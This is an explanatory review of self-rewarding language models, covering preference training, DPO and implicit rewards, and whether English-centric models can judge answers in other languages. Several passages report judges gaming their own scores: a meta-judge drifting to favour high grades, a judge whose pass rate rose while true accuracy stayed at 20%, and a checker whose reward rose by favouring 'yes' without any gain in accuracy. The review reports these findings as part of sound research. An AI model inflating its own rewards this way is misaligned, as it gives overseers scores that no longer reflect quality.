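# Self-rewarding language models and the reliability of implicit rewards from English-centric models

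## Preference training and the problem of scoring in other languages

A self-rewarding language model scores its own answers and then trains on the scores. This is a form of preference training, in which developers adjust a model using comparisons between answers (this one is better than that one) instead of single correct answers to copy. People used to supply most of the comparisons. Letting the model supply them makes training much cheaper, but the quality of the result then depends on the quality of the model's scores. Most current models learned what counts as a good answer from English examples, but their users write in many other languages, and a model that scores English answers correctly may misjudge answers in Thai or Swahili.

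### From probabilities to preferences

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$:

$$\pi(y \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.36. Long answers have tiny probabilities (about $4 \times 10^{-20}$ for two hundred tokens at 0.8 each), so researchers use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The letter $\pi$ stands for the policy, which is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

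A language model can assign high probability to poor text because pretraining, the first and largest stage of building it, raises the probability of every token in trillions of tokens of text, good and bad alike. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that the resulting model cannot separate preferred outputs from dispreferred ones. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, a Llama 3.1 model that has only been pretrained names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3, a model with further training, gives only the name and the dates of his two terms.

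Preference training supplies the missing distinction. Its raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two answers, and a mark on the answer that some judge found better. By convention $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. To learn from such pairs, developers need a rule that connects scores with choices, and the common one is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

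Here $r$ is the score of an answer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one answer scores 2 and the other 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a judge prefers the first. Equal scores give 50%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A score is therefore useful only for comparing an answer with other answers to the same prompt.

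Training from human feedback (RLHF, for reinforcement learning from human feedback) starts from a model that can already follow instructions, and takes three steps.

1. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, many thousands of times over.
2. Developers fit an explicit reward model, typically a language model with an added output layer that returns a score. They adjust it to make $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ as small as possible on average. A pair that the reward model ranks correctly by one point costs 0.31; a pair that it ranks wrongly by one point costs 1.31.
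3. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the score minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is an earlier version of the same model, usually the version from just before preference training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this movement. Developers need the penalty because a reward model only approximates the preferences of the people whose choices it was trained on. With enough optimisation, training finds bad answers that score well.

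Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives DPO from the same penalised objective as RLHF and notes that it needs two models in memory instead of four.

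### Why developers want models to score themselves

Both methods still need somebody to judge the pairs. According to Lambert, one human preference label costs from about $1 to more than $10, while a label from an AI model costs less than one cent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large project to build reward models, gives a lower human cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. The project's annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. At that pace, it would take 20 to 30 weeks to label by hand a dataset the size of UltraFeedback, a popular English dataset of about 60,000 pairs labelled by AI models. A developer would have to repeat the work for each additional language.

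English preference pairs can be machine-translated into other languages, but this leaves traces in wording and sentence structure that researchers call translationese. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that these traces degrade the data, particularly for reasoning and open-ended writing. If translation damages the better answer more than the worse one, the preference label may no longer be correct.

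So developers turn to self-reward, which trains a model using scores it gives its own output. There are three main ways to get such a score. A developer can prompt the model to assess an answer in writing and grade it (often called LLM-as-a-judge). A developer can also compute an implicit reward by comparing the probability the model assigns to an answer with the probability an earlier version assigned to it. Finally, the score can come from the model's confidence in an answer or from its consistency, meaning how often it reaches the same answer over repeated attempts. All three methods take some computing time but need no annotators.

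Labels that are easy to produce are not always useful, though. When the Skywork team added 12 million pairs without quality control to a smaller starting set, the reward model barely improved. Careful curation produced steady gains, and most of the improvement came from human-verified pairs, which made up only a couple of percent of the final data. This result concerns explicit reward models, not self-reward, but it is a reason for caution about replacing scarce good labels with an unlimited supply of doubtful ones.

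### How English the training data are

An English-centric model is one whose training text, especially its preference data, is mostly English. Few developers publish the exact share. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives it for a model with an unusually large Korean component. English makes up 72.7% of the planned text in the first stage of pretraining and 90.2% in the last, while Korean falls from 15.4% to about 6%. The later stages are much shorter than the first, so English averages about 74% over the whole run.

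Other developers report only a "multilingual" share, which is harder to interpret because the rest of the data includes code and mathematics as well as English prose. Multilingual text makes up about 4% of the pretraining data for the trillion-parameter model in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which counts Chinese as a main language alongside English. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives the share as 5% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, and the developers of the paper's own model raised German to 7.2% of the main training phase. The multilingual share is roughly 7%, spread over 17 languages, for the model family in *K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. French and Arabic make up about two thirds of the multilingual text that the team prepared, while Bengali, Urdu, Malayalam and Filipino together make up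 less than 1%.

The small share of other languages in training data is partly deliberate. *Every Activation Boosted* reports that lower-quality text in Slavic languages, Arabic or Japanese could noticeably lower a model's results on English and Chinese tests, which gives developers who care about those tests a reason to keep the share small. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia translated web pages from nine languages, including French, Japanese and Russian, into English to get more good English text. One exception is *Apertus* (2025), an open model pretrained on 1,811 languages, though the training that followed used only 149.

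The imbalance shows in what the models write. In *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave 100 instructions in seven languages to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model they call English-centric, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 0 to 10. The average was 9.60 in English, 8.34 in Spanish, 4.69 in German, 2.21 in Russian and 0.76 in Japanese. The low scores in Russian and Japanese are partly due to answers in the wrong language, so they exaggerate how badly the model handles the subject matter. The scores also measure only how well the model writes, and a model that writes poor Japanese might still recognise good Japanese when scoring it.

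Preference data are scarcer than text in any language, and open collections also lean towards English. One of the largest comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *mR3* (2025) reports that one release of 140,000 votes is 52% English, 10% Polish, 7% Russian and 5% Chinese. The other 122 languages in the release share about a quarter of the votes, or around 300 each on average. HelpSteer3-Preference, another open set, has about 40,000 human-labelled pairs but covers only 13 languages.

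Even a widely spoken language such as French can be far short of the data it needs. French made up 0.16% of the pretraining text of Llama 2 (a 2023 model) and 1.5% of an earlier open set of a million Chatbot Arena conversations, according to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). To help fill this gap, the French government opened a voting site in October 2024, which the paper describes. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes, and 89% of the prompts were in French, but licences forbid training on the answers from proprietary models. Most languages have no such project. *IndoPref* (2025) found no human preference labels in the earlier Indonesian collections that it reviewed. *CAPO* (2025) needed multilingual preference pairs for training, but four earlier projects had not released their datasets. It instead used machine translations that human editors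 had corrected, treating the corrected version as the better answer, with 100 samples for each direction of translation.

Self-reward would save the most human labelling in the languages with the fewest labels, but it is also hardest to check there, because checking a score takes the same human judgements that are missing. Experiments are needed to show whether a model that learned its preferences in English can score answers in those languages well enough to train on, and the answer depends on how researchers measure it.

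### How researchers measure scores and models

Reward accuracy is the share of preference pairs that a scorer ranks in the same order as a chosen judge, human or model. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured it on 100 pairs per language, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so a five-point gap between two scorers in one language could easily be due to chance.

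Win rate measures the trained model instead. A judge compares the trained model's answers with those of a baseline model on a fixed list of prompts, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model wins. The figure means little without knowing the baseline, since a 50% win rate is impressive against a far stronger system but shows no progress against the model's own previous version. Judges also tend to favour long answers, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for this. If it rises much less than the plain win rate, part of the apparent gain is probably due to length.

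Much of the evidence on self-reward outside English comes from X-AlpacaEval, a multilingual version of AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow open-ended instructions in English. X-AlpacaEval has 805 prompts. In their 2024 experiments, Yang and colleagues used it to compare successive versions of one model directly and to rank many models on a leaderboard.

X-AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge, GPT-4 Turbo in those experiments. OpenAI did not train it on the preferences of the model under test, so it is more independent than a self-reward, but it may have its own weaknesses outside English. Yang and colleagues defend the choice partly by citing GPT-4's agreement with the newer GPT-4o. Both models come from OpenAI, however, and could well share weaknesses. With GPT-4o as judge, a reward accuracy of 0.70 in Swahili would mean that the scorer agreed with GPT-4o on 70 of every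 100 pairs, some of which Swahili speakers might order differently.

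## How a model rewards itself by written judgement

The most direct way to get a score from a language model is to give it a marking scheme and ask for a written judgement. Researchers already used models to grade other models this way when *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, published in January 2024 by Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University, applied the method to the model in training. The paper introduced self-rewarding language models, and the later versions below all respond to weaknesses in its approach.

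### The original loop

Yuan and colleagues started from the pretrained Llama 2 70B. Before the loop could begin, they trained the model to follow instructions and grade answers, using data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people had written and ranked. To teach it to answer, they used 3,200 English instructions, each with its top-ranked human answer. To teach it to grade, they used instructions with several human-ranked answers. The rankings had no written assessments or scores, so the team had the partly trained model write them and kept only those whose scores agreed with the human order. This left 1,630 grading examples for training and 541 for testing.

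The model trained on both sets then went through the loop:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new instructions in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each instruction. It picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the answers differ.
3. The same model grades each answer out of 5, three times over. The average of the three grades is the answer's score.
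4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair. If the two scores are equal, the pair is dropped.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the new model goes back to step 1.

For example, if the four averages are 4.33, 4.00, 3.67 and 2.67, the first answer becomes the winner and the last the loser, and the middle two go unused. The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The paper describes three iterations, but the first is ordinary training on human data, so the model went through only two rounds of self-reward.

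The losing answers mattered in training. When the team instead trained a model only to copy 11,254 answers with a perfect score, it did no better than a baseline trained on the human answers alone, winning 29% of comparisons and losing 30%.

### What two rounds of self-reward changed

The table shows results for the model after training on the human data and after each of the two rounds. Reward accuracy here is agreement with human rankings on the test examples. Rank correlation measures agreement with the whole human ranking of an instruction's answers, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on the English AlpacaEval prompts. Length is the average number of characters in an answer.

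| Training data added | Reward accuracy | Rank correlation | Win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 human answers | 65.1% | 0.253 | not reported | not reported |
| 1,630 grading examples based on human rankings | 78.7% | 0.279 | 9.94% | 1,092 |
| 3,964 self-scored pairs | 80.4% | 0.331 | 15.38% | 1,552 |
| 6,942 self-scored pairs | 81.7% | 0.349 | 20.44% | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled over the two rounds, and the final model also beat Llama 2-Chat 70B, Meta's assistant built from the same pretrained model, which scored 13.87% after training on more than a million human annotations. But answers also became 2.3 times as long, and the win rates are not corrected for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. They also compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and ranked the models in the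 same order as GPT-4 did. This makes it less likely that the gain is a quirk of GPT-4, although length can sway human readers too.

The training did little to improve mathematics. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, the score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 over the two rounds, while the score for the other subjects rose from 8.55 to 9.10. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The team attributes this to the small number of reasoning tasks in Open Assistant. The marking scheme may also have contributed, since it gives points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise but none specifically for a correct result.

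### Where the ability to judge came from

Yuan and colleagues emphasise that the model became a better judge as it trained, which would let each round supply better scores for the next. Reward accuracy rose by 16.6 points in total, but 13.6 of those points came from the human-ranked examples, before the model had trained on any of its own scores. The two rounds of self-reward added only 3.0 points. Even that gain is uncertain, because the test set contains only about 500 pairs, so an accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points either way.

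The self-reward loop accounts for a larger share of the gain in rank correlation than of the gain in reward accuracy. Rank correlation rose by only 0.026 with the human-ranked examples and by another 0.070 over the two rounds of self-reward. Ties may explain the difference between the two measures. A model without the grading examples gave most answers a 4, and two answers with the same score cannot match a human order. Learning to spread its scores could therefore raise a model's reward accuracy considerably without making its judgement much better.

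The team also ran the loop without the grading examples. From the same number of instructions, it produced only 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second, partly because many scores were tied and partly because the model did not always give a score in the required format. The model still improved on its baseline but fell well behind the version that had learned from human rankings.

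The model therefore taught itself much more about answering than about judging. It could already produce better and worse answers to the same instruction and tell many of them apart, and the loop used its judgements to make the better answers more likely. Yuan and colleagues similarly describe the result as better use of knowledge the model already had. This matters for other languages because the ability to judge came from pretraining on mostly English text and from seed examples that were entirely English. The 81.7% accuracy was measured on English answers written by people rather than by the model.

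### How much depends on the scoring prompt

The prompt that Yuan and colleagues chose has the model score an answer by adding up points. An answer earns one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, a third for answering its basic elements usefully, a fourth for being clear and well organised, and a fifth for expert quality. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total.

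The team had also tried a prompt from earlier work that uses a 5-point scale but describes five complete levels of quality and has the model choose one. With the same model and test answers, reward accuracy was 65.1% for the additive prompt and 26.6% for the other. The second figure is far below chance, so it probably includes many ties counted as errors. Ties don't fully explain it, though, because the scores also had a slight negative rank correlation with the human ranking (−0.18). The team thinks the additive prompt works better because it breaks the judgement into smaller questions.

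The comparison used the model that had seen no grading examples. Training on such examples might shrink the gap, but the paper gives no figures for that case. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of models that assess other models' judgements, still lists prompt sensitivity as an open problem, along with cost and the biases that models share.

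Choosing the prompt also relied on human judgement, because the team could tell the good prompt from the bad one only by using people's rankings of the test answers. In a language without such rankings, a developer could choose the worse prompt and have no direct way to notice.

The original method used four sources of outside information: human-written answers, human rankings (used for both training and prompt selection), instructions from Llama 2-Chat, and comparisons by Anthropic's Claude 2. The team had Claude 2 compare successive versions of the model during training to decide when to stop.

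### Training the judge as well

If the judge barely improves, its scores will eventually stop being useful. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by adding a third role, the meta-judge. The model writes answers, grades them, and then, as meta-judge, compares its own written judgements to decide which applied the marking scheme better.

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 instructions and graded every answer 11 times, for about 385,000 judgements in total. For each instruction, the researchers took the answer whose grades varied most and had the model compare its judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders. The best and worst judgements formed a preference pair, and the researchers used DPO to train the model on these pairs and the usual pairs of answers.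 To stop answers growing longer, they chose the shortest high-scoring answer as the winner and the longest low-scoring answer as the loser.

Over four rounds, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while the average answer grew only from 1,899 to 2,003 characters. This is stronger evidence of better answers than the original experiment gave. A version with the same length control but no judge training reached 35.5%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the meta-judge. After three rounds the two versions were almost equal, at 35.5% with the meta-judge and 34.9% without. Most of the final gap appeared in the fourth round, when neither version was training its judge.

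The versions with and without the meta-judge differ even less when their judging is tested directly. Wu and colleagues had each model pick the best and worst of seven answers and checked how often GPT-4 agreed. Agreement rose from 55.8% to 64.5% with the meta-judge and to 64.4% without it. The meta-judge version had been about seven points ahead after the second round, but the version without it caught up. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled in advance, the meta-judge version's agreement with those labels went from 56.0% to 57.4%, well within the margin of error.

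The meta-judge also became biased towards judgements with higher scores, preferring them 63% of the time before training and 98% after one round. The judge's average grade rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds. If this kind of drift continues, scores can stop reflecting quality altogether. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that a judge's pass rate on maths problems rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%.

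The method still used outside information. The judge started from the same human-ranked Open Assistant examples, and Llama 2-Chat again supplied the instructions. Meta had also instruction-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct before the experiment, so the claim of improvement without extra human data applies only to the four rounds.

### Scoring single reasoning steps

Neither method did much for mathematics. One difficulty is that a single grade for a whole solution does not show which step went wrong. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's agreement with human judges was 0.32 when it scored complete solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for a single step.

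Their method therefore has the model judge one step at a time. The model proposes six candidates for the next step and compares each with every other. The candidate with the most wins becomes the next step of the solution. It also forms a preference pair with the candidate that has the fewest wins. If all six tie, the model goes back a step. DPO then trains the model on these pairs.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to two versions of Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's mathematics model. Over three rounds, average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 55.9% to 60.6% for the 72-billion-parameter version. With the original method, which grades whole solutions, the smaller model rose from 51.9% to 53.1% and the larger one fell from 57.1% to 55.8%.

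The gains are less broad than the averages suggest. Two of the six tests come from American mathematics competitions and, judging by the steps in their scores, contain about 30 and 40 problems. These two tests account for roughly four fifths of the larger model's average gain, and it solved eight more problems on them in total. It gained between 0.8 and 2.3 points on each of the other four. The smaller model's gains were spread more evenly and included 3.8 points on MATH, a large set of competition problems.

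As in the original experiment, the ability to judge came almost entirely from the seed data. After training on about 4,200 examples, accuracy at comparing steps rose from 57.2% to 92.8% for the smaller model and from 73.4% to 95.6% for the larger one. Three rounds of self-reward then changed either accuracy by less than one point. The test examples came from the same process as the training examples, so these accuracies partly measure how well the models learned that process.

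That process relied heavily on outside help. The team first trained a 72-billion-parameter model on PRM800K, a collection of human labels for single steps in mathematical solutions. This model picked out good and bad steps, and OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, wrote judgements of them. The team kept a judgement only when o1 agreed with the first model's choice whichever order the steps appeared in. The models also trained on 28,889 existing solutions, which o1 had divided into steps. The three rounds of self-reward started from the judge trained this way and used only the model's own comparisons.

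### Self-judging in 2026

Self-judging has since been used to train very large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek dropped separate reward models for tasks whose answers are hard to check. Instead, the model in training grades its own answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its grading and its answers together. DeepSeek still uses a small, varied set of human annotations. It calls the scoring highly robust, but its description of the method gives no accuracy figures for the judge.

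A stronger outside judge does not always help much. On four tests of open-ended answers in *Grad2Reward* (2026), a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, learned nearly as well from its own judgements as from those of models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. This may be partly because a model of that size can learn little from finer judgements.

*RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), from Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Meituan, probably has the best measured results for self-judging in 2026. Its method trains only the judge. The model receives a task, an answer written by another model, and a list of criteria. It explains its reasoning and gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. It does this eight times, and a copy of the judge scores each attempt from 0 to 4 on the quality of the reasoning. Reinforcement learning makes the attempts with above-average scores more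 likely. The updated model replaces the copy after every training step, so the judge and the copy that scores it improve together.

The form of the checker's score affected whether training improved accuracy. In an earlier design, the copy also answered yes or no. Training could raise the reward just by making "yes" more likely in both roles, and the reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 with no gain in accuracy. When the copy gave a number instead, reward and accuracy rose together.

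For Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy on a set of difficult, human-verified criteria rose from 60.8% to 73.7%. With a fixed checker, it reached only 62.7%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit because Liu and colleagues used the same set to decide when to stop training. On tests not used for that decision, the gains were smaller: 3.4 points on medical answers, 3.1 on choosing the better of two answers, and 1.6 on professional tasks. These gains are similar to the three points in the original experiment, though here the model had no human-labelled examples to prepare it for judging.

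The trained judge also produced better training data. The team used DPO to train Qwen3.6-27B on preference pairs labelled by the judge either before or after its own training. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 80.9% before DPO, 79.0% after DPO with the untrained judge's labels and 81.5% with the trained judge's. The trained judge's labels also led to higher scores than the untrained judge's on two tests of following guidelines and business procedures, by 1.6 and 1.8 points.

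Human labels never enter the reward in this method, but it still relies on outside information. The criteria came ready-made, 16 other models supplied the answers, and people verified the judgements for 100 prompts that determine when training stops. Those prompts mattered. When training of the 9-billion-parameter model continued to the end, accuracy on the difficult criteria rose further, to 75.9%, but accuracy on medical answers fell from 85.9% to 82.9%, and agreement with human ratings of summaries dropped below its starting level. The warning sign was that the checker's scores had begun to move away from the human-verified ones.

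## How a reward is read from a model's probabilities

The implicit reward needs only the probabilities of an answer under the policy and the reference model, whereas a written judgement needs a judging prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived this reward from the same penalised objective that RLHF uses.

### From the training objective to a score

The KL divergence in the RLHF objective is itself an average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. For a single prompt, the objective is therefore:

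$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

For any scoring rule $r$, this objective has an exact best policy:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula for the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score. The products generally don't add up to 1, so the formula divides them by their sum, $Z(x)$.

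The objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_r]$, and only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi_r$ is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one scores 0.1 higher than the other. With β = 0.1, the best policy produces the better answer 73% of the time. With β = 1, it does so only 52.5% of the time, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model is ten times as large.

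Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum covers every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible answers of just ten tokens. Xiao and colleagues give this as the reason for rearranging the formula. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

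The last term is still unknown, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO adjusts the policy to make this probability high for the answers the judges preferred. After training, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ works as a score for any answer, including those no judge has seen.

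However, without $Z(x)$, implicit rewards can't be compared across prompts. Suppose every possible answer to one prompt is equally excellent and every possible answer to another is equally useless. Since no answer is better than any other answer to the same prompt, the best policy matches the reference model on both prompts, and every answer to either has an implicit reward of 0. A developer therefore can't use average implicit rewards to find which prompts or languages a model handles badly.

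Rafailov and colleagues prove that this restriction comes from the preference data. Adding the same constant to every answer's score for a given prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so preference pairs contain no information about each prompt's constant. The difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt is still meaningful. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses these differences to choose training pairs.

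### A worked example

Take two answers to one prompt, with β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments.

| Answer | Log-probability under the policy | Log-probability under the reference model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −120 | −126 | 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 |
| B | −100 | −101 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The rewards differ by 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the model's implicit preference for A is 62%. Yet the policy is about 485 million times as likely to write B as A. A has the higher reward because training made it about 400 times as probable as it was under the reference model, while B became less than three times as probable.

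Changing β when computing the scores doesn't change the winner. With β = 0.01, the gap shrinks to 0.05 and the preference for A falls to 51%.

Neither model has to generate text to compute these scores. The developer runs each finished answer through both models and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The scores are much finer-grained than grades from 0 to 5, so they rarely tie, whereas the original self-rewarding loop lost many of its pairs to ties.

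### Why raw probability is a different reward

The result depends on the reference model. If that model is unavailable, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets the reference probability to 1 for every answer, which leaves only the policy's probability. In the example, A would then score −12 and B −10, reversing the ranking.

Some researchers use the policy's probability as a self-reward on purpose. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the reward is $\log\pi(y\mid x)$. It calls this score LLM-as-a-judge, although the model writes no judgement and the score measures its confidence. Training on this score makes likely answers likelier. It also tends to favour short answers, because each extra token lowers the total log-probability. SimPO, a variant of DPO that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, reduces this effect by averaging the log-probability over the tokens, but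 it too has no reference model.

An implicit reward can score a good answer above a bad one even when the policy would almost never write the good one. Razin, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), using a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. A correct answer is a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding such a route is believed to be much harder than checking one. After training, the implicit reward of a small model, Pythia-1B, ranked correct routes above incorrect ones in 99.3% of unseen pairs, but the model generated no correct routes itself.

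Both results are possible because the implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference model. With β = 0.1, a correct answer scores 0.5 higher than an incorrect one if its probability relative to the reference model has grown about 148 times as much as the incorrect answer's. An answer that starts at a probability of one in a trillion can gain that much and still almost never be generated. The implicit reward may therefore be useful in a language that a model writes badly, provided that training changed the probabilities in the right direction in that language.

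### Where the information comes from

Before DPO begins, the policy and the reference model are identical. Every probability ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the implicit reward can't distinguish between answers. All of its information comes from later training. In ordinary DPO, this information comes from the preference pairs, the human or AI judges who labelled them, and how the model extends those labels to new answers.

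*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that DPO depends on the quality and coverage of its preference data and may inherit that data's biases. If the winning answers in the original pairs were often long, the implicit reward may favour longer answers. If all the pairs were in English, they did not directly teach the model what makes one Thai answer better than another.

### Training a model on its own implicit rewards

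In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues asked whether a DPO model could label its own answers to make use of unlabelled prompts. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, using two models already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback: Zephyr-7B-beta, based on a model from the French company Mistral, and Llama-3-8B-DPO, based on one from Meta. Each round followed the original self-rewarding loop, but with a fixed set of prompts and 16 answers to each. The team scored every answer with the implicit reward, comparing the current model with the version from one round earlier, and subtracted a penalty for length. Before running DPO, they mixed some original UltraFeedback pairs into the new ones.

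The length penalty was crucial. Without it, the winners in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. The researchers chose the penalty that brought this difference closest to zero, 0.023 per character, which left the winners 21 characters shorter. When they trained Zephyr on its own pairs alone, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.69% to 18.88% with the penalty but only to 13.32% without it. Doubling the penalty cut the average answer from 2,109 characters to 876 and the win rate to 14.40%. The uncorrected implicit reward therefore did little to improve this model, because training on it mostly made the answers longer.

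The team mixed in original pairs, which it calls experience replay, to stop the model from forgetting its first preference training. The best share of original pairs was 50% for Zephyr, which raised its best win rate by 1.8 points compared with no replay, and 10% for Llama, which raised its best win rate by 0.6 points. These differences are small for a test with 805 prompts, and a 25% share gave Zephyr a lower result than no replay.

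The next table gives length-controlled win rates on the English AlpacaEval prompts. For the written judgement, the model graded its answers with the prompt from the original self-rewarding experiment. In the rows for original pairs, the team continued DPO on the UltraFeedback data.

| Model and training pairs | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, implicit reward | 12.69% | 19.03% | 20.71% | 14.02% |
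| Zephyr, written judgement | 12.69% | 15.36% | 14.14% | 13.95% |
| Zephyr, original pairs only | 12.69% | 13.40% | 4.96% | not reported |
| Llama, implicit reward | 18.20% | 25.08% | 27.55% | 20.61% |
| Llama, written judgement | 18.20% | 20.30% | 21.80% | 16.86% |
| Llama, original pairs only | 18.20% | 20.22% | 21.04% | not reported |

Two rounds with the implicit reward raised Zephyr's score by 8.0 points and Llama's by 9.4. Both models also improved on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, with a Mistral model as judge. The comparison with written judgements is less conclusive because Zephyr and Llama had received no grading examples, which produced most of the improvement in judging in the original experiment.

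Some of the gain probably doesn't depend on accurate labels. Chen and colleagues suspect that much of it comes from training on the model's own recent answers. These include the bad answers the model currently tends to write, so DPO can lower their probability directly, which it can't do if a fixed dataset lacks them. On 500 of the pairs from Zephyr's first round, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time. Two explicit reward models did worse in the same test, although *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found explicit models more accurate on generated answers.

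The third round erased most of the improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because every round reused the same prompts. The way the score is built may also contribute. In the second round, the implicit reward measures the change made by the first round, in which 90% of Llama's pairs carried the model's own labels. Each later score is therefore further removed from the original preferences, except for the replayed pairs. A developer also needs an outside test to know to stop after the second round.

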